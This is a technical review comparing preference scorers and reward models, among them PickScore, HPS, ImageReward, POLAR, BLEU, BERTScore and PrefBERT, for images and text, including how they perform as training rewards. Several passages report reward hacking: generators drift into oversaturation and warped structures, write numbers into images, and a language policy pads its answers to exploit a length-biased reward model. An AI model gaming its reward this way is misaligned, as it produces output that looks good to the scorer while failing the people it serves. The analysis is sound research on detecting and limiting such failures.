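Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app in which users write a prompt, see two images and pick the better one or declare a tie. They used 583,747 of these choices to train PickScore, which has the same form as CLIP's own similarity:

$$s(x,y)=T\;E_T(x)\cdot E_I(y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, whose embedding serves as the anchor, $y$ is the image, and $T$ is a constant that scales the cosine. The loss for a pair with a clear winner is the Bradley–Terry loss. PickScore is still a similarity between a text and an image, so its advantage over CLIP comes entirely from the new weights in the two encoders. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs, which is less than one full pass over the data, and took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

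In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) also fine-tuned the same size of CLIP (ViT-H/14), using 645,090 comparisons by paid annotators, to make HPS v2. Their test set has 400 prompts, each with nine or ten images ranked by ten people. An earlier version, from *Human Preference Score* (2023), had raised agreement with people from 56.8% to 61.5%, while people agreed with each other 63.5% of the time.

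*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a scorer of the same name on about 130,000 comparisons and tested it on 6,399. The scorer adds a small network that outputs the score to BLIP, a different vision-language encoder from CLIP, so its gain over CLIP includes the effect of changing encoders. Without preference training, BLIP's similarity score reached 57.8% accuracy.

| Test set | Guessing | Untrained CLIP | Trained scorer | People |
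|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (500 pairs) | 56.8% | 60.8% | PickScore, 70.5% | 68.0% |
| HPD v2 (153,000 comparisons) | 50% | 65.1% | HPS v2, 83.3% | 78.1% |
| ImageReward (6,399 pairs) | 50% | 54.8% | ImageReward, 65.1% | 65.3% |

Guessing scores 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic because Kirstain and colleagues' metric gives half a point when either the user's label or the scorer's prediction, but not both, is a tie. CLIP scores only 4 points higher than guessing, and PickScore scores nearly 14 points higher.

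The last column shows how much room there was to improve. On the other two test sets, it gives the rate at which two annotators agree. ImageReward has nearly reached that rate. HPS v2 exceeds it because it learned from many annotators and so approximates their average taste. A single person agrees with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time, still more often than HPS v2 does. Wu and colleagues tuned their training settings on the test set, so HPS v2's 83.3% is slightly high, though results for most of the settings they report differ by less than a point.

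Kirstain et al. call PickScore's result superhuman. Their human experts were friends and colleagues who saw only the prompt and the images, while the user who made the choice also knew what picture they wanted. This made the experts' 68.0% easier to beat.

In a side experiment, they tried a loss closer to CLIP's original one, in which the chosen image has to score higher than both the rejected image and the images for all the other prompts in the batch. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.2%. This fits the argument of Li, Fan and colleagues that comparisons with unrelated examples teach a scorer about topic. Two images for the same prompt usually share a topic, so people choose between them on other grounds, which the untrained similarity may not capture.

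### A head trained on ratings of beauty

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a trained head on frozen CLIP embeddings, so it falls between the untrained similarity and the fine-tuned scorers. *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), a survey, describes version 2 as five layers added to a frozen CLIP encoder and fitted by regression to human ratings. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the predictor, its developer Christoph Schuhmann used three sets of 1-to-10 ratings, covering photographs, generated images and logos. He chose simple linear layers because they "worked best just from visual inspection".

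The predictor is a poor test of what a head alone can learn from preferences, because it differs from PickScore in more than the frozen encoder. It never receives the prompt, so a beautiful picture of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a teapot. It was trained on ratings of how single images look, while PickScore was trained on choices between two images for the same prompt. It also uses a smaller CLIP model.

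Its results depend heavily on the test set:

| Test set | Untrained CLIP | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8% | 56.8% |
| HPD v2 | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| ImageReward | 54.8% | 57.4% |

The predictor does no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic, but on HPD v2 it comes within 7 points of HPS v2. The way Wu and colleagues collected the HPD v2 data probably explains much of this difference. The test images come from nine generators of very different quality, so one image in a pair is often plainly worse, whatever the prompt. Wu and colleagues also told annotators to rank a more attractive and faithful image above one that fits the prompt better, and to decide by the prompt when the two looked about equally good. The Pick-a-Pic images came from a few similar generators, and the people judging them had written the prompts.

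Xu and colleagues mixed the two frozen scores, CLIP's similarity and the aesthetic score, in varying proportions. The mixture was more accurate than either score alone but far less accurate than ImageReward, which was trained on preferences.

### How much needs a new encoder

Fine-tuning CLIP on preferences both adds labels and changes the encoder. None of the three 2023 papers uses its preference data to train only a head on frozen CLIP. Xu and colleagues put a small network on CLIP in place of BLIP and got 63.0%, but they describe the training only as similar to ImageReward's. The best version of ImageReward kept 70% of the encoder's layers fixed and trained the rest.

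In the closest test, Wu and colleagues varied how many layers of each CLIP encoder they trained. The image encoder has 32 layers and the text encoder has 24.

| Image layers trained | Text layers trained | Accuracy on HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 65.1% |
| none | last 11 | 78.4% |
| last 5 | last 11 | 82.3% |
| last 20 | none | 82.9% |
| last 20 | last 11 | 83.3% |

In the second row, only the text anchors change, and every image keeps its original CLIP embedding. Changing the anchors alone accounts for 13.3 of the 18.2 points gained. Most of the information needed to predict these annotators' choices was therefore already in the frozen image embeddings, but the original text anchors weighted it incorrectly.

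A little algebra shows how moving the anchors can do so much. Suppose that training adds the same vector $w$ to the anchor $t(x)$ of every prompt. Apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the order of images for one prompt, the score becomes

$$\big(t(x)+w\big)\cdot e(y)=t(x)\cdot e(y)+w\cdot e(y)$$

The first term is the original CLIP similarity. The second is a linear head that scores every image regardless of the prompt, much as an aesthetic predictor does. Nobody has shown that HPS v2's text encoder learned this solution, but it is plausible because the aesthetic predictor scored 76.8% on the same test.

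Training image layers as well adds about 5 points, 4 of which come from the last five layers. Some of this gain may reflect the limits of a dot product rather than information missing from the embeddings, because the score in the second row is still linear in the image embedding. *PAL* (2024) trained a two-layer network on frozen CLIP-H embeddings with the Pick-a-Pic data, using one consumer graphics card. It reports an accuracy 2% above PickScore's on the part of the test set where neither method had an unfair advantage from its training data. PAL also models differences in taste between users, so the result does not perfectly isolate the effect of the frozen encoder. Even so, it is good evidence that preference scorers don't need a fine-tuned encoder.

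*Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) makes the comparison under matched conditions, though for a different task. It uses 1,000 dog images and a larger model's judgements of how similar they are in breed, coat texture, background and other respects. On 250 new images, the rank correlation with those judgements was 0.621 for a linear head, 0.759 for a small nonlinear network and 0.816 for LoRA, which trains small additions to the encoder's own weights. LoRA and the nonlinear network had almost exactly the same number of trained parameters. The nonlinear network closed about 70% of the gap between the linear head and LoRA. These are a model's judgements of similarity, so the proportions may not carry over to human preferences.

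Heads trained on preferences predate PickScore. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the DALL·E 2 paper, fitted a linear head to frozen CLIP image embeddings with the Bradley–Terry loss, using 15,000 human comparisons. OpenAI's researchers used the head to choose settings before they paid for human evaluations.

Labels also seem to have diminishing returns. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with BLIP, training on 1,000 prompts raised accuracy from 57.8% to 63.1%. Training on eight times as many prompts added only 2 more points.

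### Newer images and larger encoders

The image generators of 2023 often made basic mistakes, and a scorer could do fairly well by detecting them. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected a new dataset, HPDv3, with images from newer generators and high-quality photographs. Between 9 and 19 people judged most of the image pairs. Their scorer, also called HPSv3, replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters. They trained the whole model on 1.5 million comparisons.

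| Scorer | Accuracy on HPDv3 |
|---|---|
| Untrained CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 48.6% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% |
| HPS v2 | 65.3% |
| PickScore | 65.6% |
| CLIP trained on the HPSv3 data | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B trained on the HPSv3 data | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% |

Untrained CLIP is now slightly worse than guessing, probably because recent generators nearly always draw the right subject. A measure of topic therefore does little to separate good images from bad. The aesthetic predictor's score may be too high, because Ma and colleagues used that same predictor to select the photographs, keeping the top 10% in each category.

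Training CLIP on the new labels improves it by 14.9 points, and replacing it with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model adds another 13.4. Only 0.6 of those 13.4 points come from a special loss that allows for uncertain labels, so the new encoder matters almost as much as the labels here. This split is rough because Ma and colleagues trained all the encoders under identical conditions, which may have suited Qwen better. CLIP trained on the new data does slightly worse than PickScore and HPS v2, which also started from CLIP but were trained on older data.

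Without preference training, CLIP similarity is poor at ranking whole generators as well as single images. Across eleven generators, its ranking has a correlation of 0.30 with the human ranking, compared with 0.94 for HPSv3. Two years earlier, Kirstain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 for CLIP across 45 versions of four generators.

### Selecting images and training on the scores

Predicting which of two images people will prefer is easier than picking the best of many, where an image with a mistakenly high score can win. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images for each of 100 prompts and had people compare the image PickScore scored highest with images selected by other methods. People chose PickScore's image over CLIP's 71.3% of the time, over a random image 82.0%, and over the aesthetic predictor's 85.1%. By this indirect measure, CLIP similarity was useful for selecting images,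 and the aesthetic predictor was no better than chance. In examples where PickScore and CLIP disagreed, PickScore often scored the prettier image higher, sometimes even when it matched the prompt less well.

Training a generator on a score optimizes for that score more strongly than using it to select images does. Xu and colleagues compared the two using Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open generator that makes an image by removing noise over 40 steps. Their training method, ReFL, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image, scores it, and uses the scorer's gradient to adjust the generator. The table shows how often people preferred the resulting images to those from the unmodified generator.

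| Scorer | Best of 64 images | One image after ReFL |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 67.2% | 52.9% |
| PickScore | 72.2% | 56.9% |
| ImageReward | 73.3% | 58.4% |

All three preference scores improved the generator, but selection gave much larger gains. ImageReward's lead may be partly due to the test prompts, which come from the same collection as its training data.

The same experiments include a clear case of overoptimisation. RAFT, another method, generates ten images per prompt and fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring one. With ImageReward as the scorer, the fine-tuned generator won 49.9% of comparisons with the original after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting.

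Preference-trained generators show fairly consistent visible faults. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPS. The images became more vivid and then unrealistically saturated, and they matched the prompt less well on separate checks of objects and meaning. Soon after 1,200 training steps, the quality measures collapsed. The generator also drew warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one image, a human body with a bear's head. Ma and colleagues report excessive colour and mismatches with the prompt when PickScore guides repeated selection.

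Such errors get through because the scorers barely detect them. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs, each with one intact image and one with a structural fault. HPS ranked the intact image higher in 53% of pairs, the aesthetic predictor in 42% and ImageReward in about 68%. For a prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave the intact image 0.3293 and the faulty one 0.3362. On the usual scale, which multiplies the cosine by 100, that gap corresponds to a predicted 67% chance that people prefer the faulty image.

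There is less evidence on training with CLIP similarity alone. The recent systems that Hong and colleagues list, such as DanceGRPO and AR-GRPO, combine CLIP with a preference score, so it is hard to tell which one caused a fault. Older generators such as VQGAN+CLIP provide a partial substitute. VQGAN+CLIP uses no preference data and adjusts each image step by step to raise its CLIP similarity to the prompt. The HPD v2 test set includes its images, so CLIP's 65.1% accuracy there before preference training partly reflects its accuracy on images optimised for a high CLIP score.

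Preference training may not remove this weakness completely. In Wu and colleagues' test set, HPS v2 predicts human choices more accurately than annotators agree with one another for all 36 pairings of image sources that exclude VQGAN+CLIP, but less accurately for six of the nine that include it. When VQGAN+CLIP is paired with VQ-Diffusion, HPS v2 is 51.5% accurate, while annotators agree 65.3% of the time. HPS v2 may have kept some of CLIP's errors because its training started from CLIP's weights. This explanation is tentative because FuseDream, which also uses CLIP to search for images, does not show the same pattern.

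*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a more direct example of a fault from similarity training. For one of its rewards, which uses no human preferences, a vision-language model describes the image, and the description is scored by how similar in meaning it is to the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals.

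A preference-trained generator can be better than the original despite its faults. On WISE, a benchmark for image generators, training on HPS raised Janus-Pro's realism from 0.355 to 0.452 and its consistency with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.296. Hong and colleagues then added a second reward, for which the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B estimates the probability that an image has no structural faults. They refined the wording of the model's instructions using about 200 labelled images and left its weights unchanged. The model preferred the structurally sound image in 80% of their test pairs. Adding this reward to HPS raised realism to 0.576, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.612 to 0.547.

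## Predicting which of two text answers people prefer

CLIP can compare an image with its prompt because the prompt describes the image. A question doesn't describe its answer in that way, so a similarity reward for text usually compares the answer with a reference answer. This gives the reward a good answer to the same question, which most reward models don't have.

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested frozen embeddings and trained reward models on the same pairs of answers. They also tested their own reward model, POLAR, which both learns from human rankings and uses a reference answer.

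### A test with the best answer as the anchor

Most of the test questions come from *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built mainly from real conversations with chatbots. Fourteen language models answered its questions. For each question, GPT-4 listed five key features of a good answer, then scored every answer on a 5-point scale by how well it matched them. Dou and colleagues added questions from users of online platforms, and human annotators ranked the answers to these. Their results by task combine the two sources.

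For each question, the top-ranked answer is the reference, and the scorer must score the second-ranked answer above the third. The frozen scorer, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, favors whichever answer's embedding is closer to the reference's.

| Scorer | Uses the reference? | Preference data for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | yes | none for this task | 65.5% |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | no | over 2.4 million examples | 66.7% |
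| Skywork-Reward-27B | no | 80,000 pairs | 72.4% |
| POLAR-1.8B | yes | 150,000 ranked sets of three | 74.0% |

The embedding nearly matches the weaker of the two conventional reward models and trails the stronger one by 6.9 points. When Dou and colleagues added the reference to the conventional models' prompts, accuracy fell to 64.5% for InternLM2 and 70.6% for Skywork. Neither model had learned to use a reference, so the drop does not mean that references are useless to trained reward models.

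### How POLAR learns to compare answers

POLAR's network takes the prompt, the reference answer and the candidate answer as one sequence, so it can compare individual words and numbers in the two answers. A linear head then produces the score. An embedding model encodes each text separately, so the comparison can't use any detail missing from a text's vector.

It learns in two stages. The first uses 184 language models and intermediate versions of models. One of them continues the opening of a text twice, producing $a_1$ and $a_2$, and another continues it once, producing $b$. With $a_1$ as the reference, POLAR has to score $a_2$ above $b$:

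$$\mathcal L_1=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with authorship in place of preference. Nobody has to label the texts, because the researchers already know which model wrote each one. The 1.8-billion-parameter version started from an existing language model and trained on about 940 billion tokens of such text, which took 57 hours on 320 GPUs.

The second stage brings in human judgement. Annotators rank three answers to the same prompt, $y_1$ above $y_2$ above $y_3$, and the best one serves as the reference:

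$$\mathcal L_2=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,y_2)-r(x,y_1,y_3)\big)$$

The test has exactly this form, which gives POLAR an advantage over the conventional reward models beyond access to the reference.

In one of the paper's examples, the larger model, POLAR-7B, scores answers to the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The reference is a sentence with the correct number, 3. A copy of that sentence with 2 in place of 3 gets a reward of −9.5, while a correct answer in different words, "The word 'strawberry' contains 3 'r's", gets −1.3. POLAR therefore does not simply reward the text that looks most like the reference.

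Dou and colleagues say the embedding is less accurate because it measures surface similarity, while POLAR measures whether two answers come from similar policies. The average results only weakly support this explanation. After the first stage, when POLAR has learned only to recognise answers from the same policy, its accuracy is 66.3%, almost the same as the embedding's. The human rankings in the second stage add 7.7 points, so most of the improvement in predicting preferences comes from learning what people prefer, as with CLIP and PickScore.

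The first stage matters more when the scorer is used to train a policy. Dou and colleagues trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct, a language model, with several rewards and measured its average score on 20 benchmarks.

| Training of the policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Direct fine-tuning on the reference answers | 56.4 |
| Reward model with human rankings but no reference | 57.6 |
| The same, with a reference | 59.5 |
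| POLAR-1.8B, with both training stages | 62.6 |

With the same human rankings, adding a reference improved the result by 1.9 points, and adding the authorship stage improved it by another 3.1. The reward model was still competitive at ranking answers without that stage, so ranking accuracy did not fully predict how well a reward model would train a policy.

### Where the embedding wins and loses

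The results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The paper doesn't list the number of pairs per task, so the second column below gives estimates that reproduce the trained scorers' percentages.

| Task | Pairs (estimated) | Embedding | Skywork | POLAR-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 1,370 | 66.1% | 75.9% | 74.2% |
| Language-processing tasks | 286 | 62.8% | 71.3% | 68.5% |
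| Chat | 177 | 71.1% | 72.3% | 75.1% |
| Brainstorming | 159 | 61.8% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| STEM | 84 | 72.9% | 54.8% | 79.8% |
| Creative writing | 76 | 78.1% | 56.6% | 85.5% |
| Coding | 76 | 47.1% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Question answering | 71 | 57.1% | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| Role playing | 68 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Multilingual | 26 | 64.0% | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Instruction following | 26 | 50.0% | 69.2% | 73.1% |
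| Reasoning | 13 | 77.8% | 53.9% | 69.2% |

The embedding beats Skywork by 18 points on STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and by 21 points on creative writing. Both tasks have enough pairs that these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The embedding's access to a reference answer probably explains the STEM result. A reward model without the reference has to work out the correct answer, while the embedding only needs to detect agreement with a good one. POLAR also has the reference and does better still.

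The result for creative writing is harder to explain, because there are many good ways to write a story. The reference may indicate the right length, form and tone, which a single vector can capture.

On coding and instruction following, the embedding is no better than guessing. Both can depend on small details. One wrong symbol may make a program fail, and one extra paragraph may break an instruction even if the answer otherwise closely resembles the reference. The estimated numbers of pairs are small, particularly the 26 for instruction following, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

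The loss on harmlessness is much better established. GPT-4's scores for this part of RMB separate refusals from harmful answers, but they also rank some harmless answers above others. Zhou and colleagues note, for example, that a request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while a message about self-harm also calls for compassion. Two replies can both decline a request but differ in firmness or compassion, and their similarity to a third reply may not show which is better.

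### What the average depends on

Harmlessness makes up more than half of the estimated pairs, so the overall average largely reflects performance on that task. The ranking of the scorers changes with the weighting:

| Weighting | Embedding | InternLM2 | Skywork | POLAR-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | 65.5% | 66.7% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| All pairs except harmlessness | 64.8% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 73.8% |
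| Every task counts equally | 65.0% | 64.0% | 66.5% | 74.8% |

Without the harmlessness task, Skywork's lead over the embedding falls from 6.9 points to about 3, a gap that chance could plausibly produce with roughly 1,060 pairs. If every task counts equally, the embedding scores higher than InternLM2. POLAR scores well above the embedding under all three weightings.

Some of the embedding's percentages also don't fit the estimated number of pairs in each category. For reasoning, the other scorers' results are all multiples of one thirteenth, such as 9 out of 13 (69.2%), but the embedding's 77.8% falls between 10 out of 13 (76.9%) and 11 out of 13 (84.6%). It does match 7 out of 9. The embedding's results for STEM, creative writing, coding and question answering don't fit the estimated counts either, but they are within a percentage point of values that would.

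The embedding may have been tested on a slightly different set of pairs, or the table may contain errors. The embedding's overall average fits the estimated mix of tasks, so a large difference in the test set seems unlikely. But its results for individual tasks are best treated as approximate, and its reasoning result as almost meaningless.

The choice of reference also matters. In this test, the reference is known to be the best available answer by the same standard that decides which of the other two is better. A developer normally has to obtain a reference before anyone has compared it with the outputs.

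An invented example shows how this can help. Suppose the top answer to a question has all five of GPT-4's key features, the second has features 2 to 5, and the third has only features 1 and 2. The second answer shares four features with the top one and the third shares two, so similarity to the top answer ranks them correctly. If the reference were instead an answer with features 1 to 3, the second and third answers would each share two features with it, and similarity couldn't rank them.

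Most of the test measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of three annotators and found agreement of 75.4% on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. A scorer that always agreed with those annotators would therefore score only about 75% to 78% on similar pairs from RMB. POLAR's 74.0% is close to that level, and scores above it might reflect closer agreement with GPT-4 more than with people.

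On Zhou and colleagues' leaderboard for this benchmark, Skywork-Reward-27B ranked only 14th of 19 scorers. InternLM2-Reward-20B ranked 12th, and the smaller Skywork-Reward-8B ranked sixth. The leaderboard uses different comparisons and no references, so the order might change in the other test. It still suggests that the embedding could trail the best conventional reward models by more than 6.9 points.

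### Word overlap and human votes

A scorer can also measure closeness to a reference without embeddings, by counting shared words. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BLEUBERI* on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. They used about 900 votes, with no ties. Unlike the references in the POLAR test, theirs came from other language models that answered the questions independently of the vote.

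Their main measure is BLEU, which researchers originally designed for machine translation. It looks at every run of one to four consecutive words in the output and calculates the share that also occurs in the reference:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}w_n\log p_n\Big)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word runs that match the reference, and the weights $w_n$ are normally one quarter each. The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is $e^{1-r/c}$, where $r$ is the length of the reference and $c$ is the length of the output. The penalty prevents a very short output from getting a high score by containing only a few matching words.

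BLEU can score a wrong answer above a correct one if the wrong answer's wording is closer to the reference, as in the strawberry example. Ignoring punctuation and capital letters, the sentence with the wrong number shares 7 of its 8 words with the reference, 5 of its 7 two-word runs, 3 of its 6 three-word runs and 2 of its 5 four-word runs, which gives a BLEU of 0.59. The correct answer in different words shares no four-word run with the reference, so its BLEU is zero without smoothing. Chang and colleagues use smoothing, which replaces such zeros with small positive values, but the wrong answer would still score higher.

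On real votes, BLEU does surprisingly well despite such errors:

| Scorer | Source of the reference | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model | 60.9% |
| Prefer the longer answer | none | 65.1% |
| BLEU | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU | Claude-3.7-Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU | five models together | 74.2% |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | none | 76.7% |
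| Skywork reward model, 27 billion parameters | none | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which would put it below the smaller one. BLEU with five references is 1.4 or 3.4 points behind the larger model, depending on which figure is correct. With 900 votes, neither gap is large enough to rule out chance.

The quality of the reference matters more than that gap. With a reference from the very small Qwen model, BLEU matches voters' choices less often than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Using a reference from Claude or GPT-4o instead raises BLEU's agreement with voters by at least 11 points.

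Even a strong model can write references that work less well. Gemini-2.5-Pro's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, BLEU tended to agree less with human preferences when references and answers differed more in length (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched runs of words, which obscure the differences between the two answers.

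BLEU's brevity penalty may add to the problem. Suppose one answer has 100 words and another has 130. With a 160-word reference, the penalty multiplies their scores by 0.55 and 0.79, which favors the longer answer by a factor of 1.4. With a 450-word reference, the multipliers are 0.03 and 0.09, and the factor rises to 2.8. So with a longer reference, BLEU behaves more like the rule that prefers the longer answer, which agrees with voters only 65.1% of the time.

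Using several references reduces both problems. BLEU compares the output's length with the closest reference length and credits phrases that occur in any reference. Agreement rises with the number of references up to five, but using five improves agreement by only about two points over the best single reference.

### What embeddings add to word overlap

BLEU treats "car" and "automobile" as completely different words. BERTScore uses embeddings to recognise such similarities. A frozen language model gives every token in the output and in the reference its own embedding, which depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore then finds the closest match for each token in the other text. For output embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and reference embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_k$:

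$$P=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\cos(u_i,v_j),\qquad R=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_i\cos(u_i,v_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ falls when the output contains material with no counterpart in the reference, and recall $R$ falls when the output leaves out something the reference includes. The final score $F$ is high only if both are high. The method keeps one vector per token, whereas the POLAR test uses one for the whole answer.

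Chang and colleagues show in a chart, without giving an exact figure, that BERTScore agreed with Chatbot Arena voters about as well as BLEU did. ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, also did about as well. Embeddings therefore seem to have added little to counting words when predicting these votes. One possible reason is that a measure that allows for synonyms can also miss a wrong number. In the two strawberry sentences, the numbers 2 and 3 have the same role and the same neighbouring words, so their embeddings may well be similar.

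The results by type of question suggest that embeddings could still help in some areas. Chang and colleagues sorted 18,219 votes by type and used Claude's answers as references. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They attribute the poor results to the many ways of writing the same mathematical expression. In the POLAR test, the embedding also did well on creative writing, but unlike BLEU, it was strong on STEM and no better than guessing on code.

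This is the pattern to expect if word overlap better catches exact details and embeddings better recognise equivalent statements. It is only a hint, because the two studies used different questions, references and labels. A more direct test would compare BLEU and a whole-answer embedding on the same pairs, which neither study did.

References also appear to provide information that reward models don't capture. When Chang and colleagues put BLEU and reward model scores on a common scale and averaged them, the average agreed with voters more often than either score alone. In one example, a user asks for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The preferred answer has the same figure of 6.1 billion and the same language headings as the reference. Its BLEU score is 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an answer with wrong figures.

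BLEU also worked as a training reward. Chang and colleagues trained three language models with GRPO on 5,000 difficult prompts, using either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU and to 45.9 with the reward model. The reward model beat BLEU by 2.4 points on Qwen2.5-3B, while BLEU was 0.6 points ahead on Llama-3.1-8B. But fine-tuning directly on the reference answers for the same number of steps, without any reward, brought Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8 and Qwen2.5-3B to a higher score than either reward did. BERTScore performed similarly to BLEU in a separate run on 1,000 prompts.

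## Training language models on similarity to a reference answer

A scorer that ranks existing answers fairly well can still be a poor training reward, because the policy learns to write whatever the scorer overrates. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this for four rewards on the same prompts. Two measure similarity to a reference answer without training anything, and the other two come from trained networks.

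### Four rewards on the same prompts

The 29,536 training prompts come from three collections. ELI5 contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Alpaca contains instructions with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. LongForm pairs documents written by people with instructions that a language model generated to fit them. Every prompt therefore has a reference answer, and the answers average 185 words.

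The two untrained rewards are BERTScore, which matches the token embeddings of the model's answer and the reference, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words they share. One of the trained rewards, GRM-LLaMA-3B, is a conventional reward model with three billion parameters, trained on 80,000 preference pairs. It doesn't use the reference.

The other trained reward is the researchers' own PrefBERT, a text encoder with 150 million parameters. It processes the reference and the answer as one string, without the prompt, and turns the resulting embedding $h$ into a score between 0 and 1:

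$$\hat r=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Li, Chang and colleagues trained PrefBERT on 19,000 answers, each rated from 1 to 5 for quality relative to a reference. They rescaled each rating $s$ to $(s-1)/4$ and trained the network to minimise the squared error. Like POLAR, PrefBERT both uses a reference and has learned from judgements of quality.

They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO, using four answers per prompt, and separately fine-tuned the same models directly on the reference answers. GPT-4, given the reference answers, then rated the models' answers to the test prompts from 1 to 5.

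| Training | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B reward | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| Direct fine-tuning on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |

Both trained scorers improved both policies. BERTScore made the larger policy slightly worse and the smaller one much worse. The share of the smaller policy's answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher fell from 39% to 6.5%.

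Li, Chang and colleagues suggest that the similarity rewards gave too weak a signal. During training of the 3B policy, the average BERTScore reward rose by only 0.25 and the average ROUGE-L reward by 0.05. A weak signal is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower ratings, because a narrow range of rewards doesn't weaken GRPO's updates, and a policy whose rating drops by 0.74 has clearly responded to its reward. Instead, the signal pushed the smaller policy towards answers that GPT-4 rated lower.

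### What people thought of the answers

Four of the researchers also rated answers from the 3B policies without knowing which model had written each one. Their ratings change the ranking considerably.

| Training of the 3B policy | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Share that people rated 4 or 5 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
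| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B reward | 3.99 | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |

The policy trained with the conventional reward model drops from first place to last. It had learned to write long answers, which by step 60 were reaching the 1,024-token limit. The annotators found them wordy and sometimes incomplete. GPT-4 gave them high ratings even though its instructions listed conciseness as a criterion. Li, Chang and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of language-model judges to rate longer answers higher.

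BERTScore prevented this kind of overoptimisation. The policy trained with it wrote 180 words per answer, close to the references' average of 185. Padding an answer isn't rewarded, because it lowers BERTScore's precision. A conventional reward model has no reference answer to compare length with.

The human results are less precise than they look. The researchers sampled 150 prompts, but most of the overall percentages are multiples of 1/82, which suggests about 82 ratings per model. With so few ratings, PrefBERT's 9.5-point lead over BERTScore in the share of good answers could easily be due to chance. PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is also lower than its average on each of the three collections (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

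The gap of 0.68 between BERTScore and the conventional reward model is harder to attribute to chance. But the annotators also ranked the answers, and those rankings favour BERTScore by much less. The rankings convert to win rates of 16.4% for BERTScore, 14.8% for the reward model and 12.6% for the untrained policy, out of a total of 100% across seven models. Hiding the models' names may also have had little effect, since a 710-word answer is easy to recognise.

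The sample outputs show problems with both kinds of reward. One prompt asks the model to categorise machine learning, natural language processing and robotics. The BERTScore policy only defines each term, a response that Li, Chang and colleagues criticise as generic. The reference answer also only defines the terms, so on this prompt a similarity reward would have encouraged that fault.

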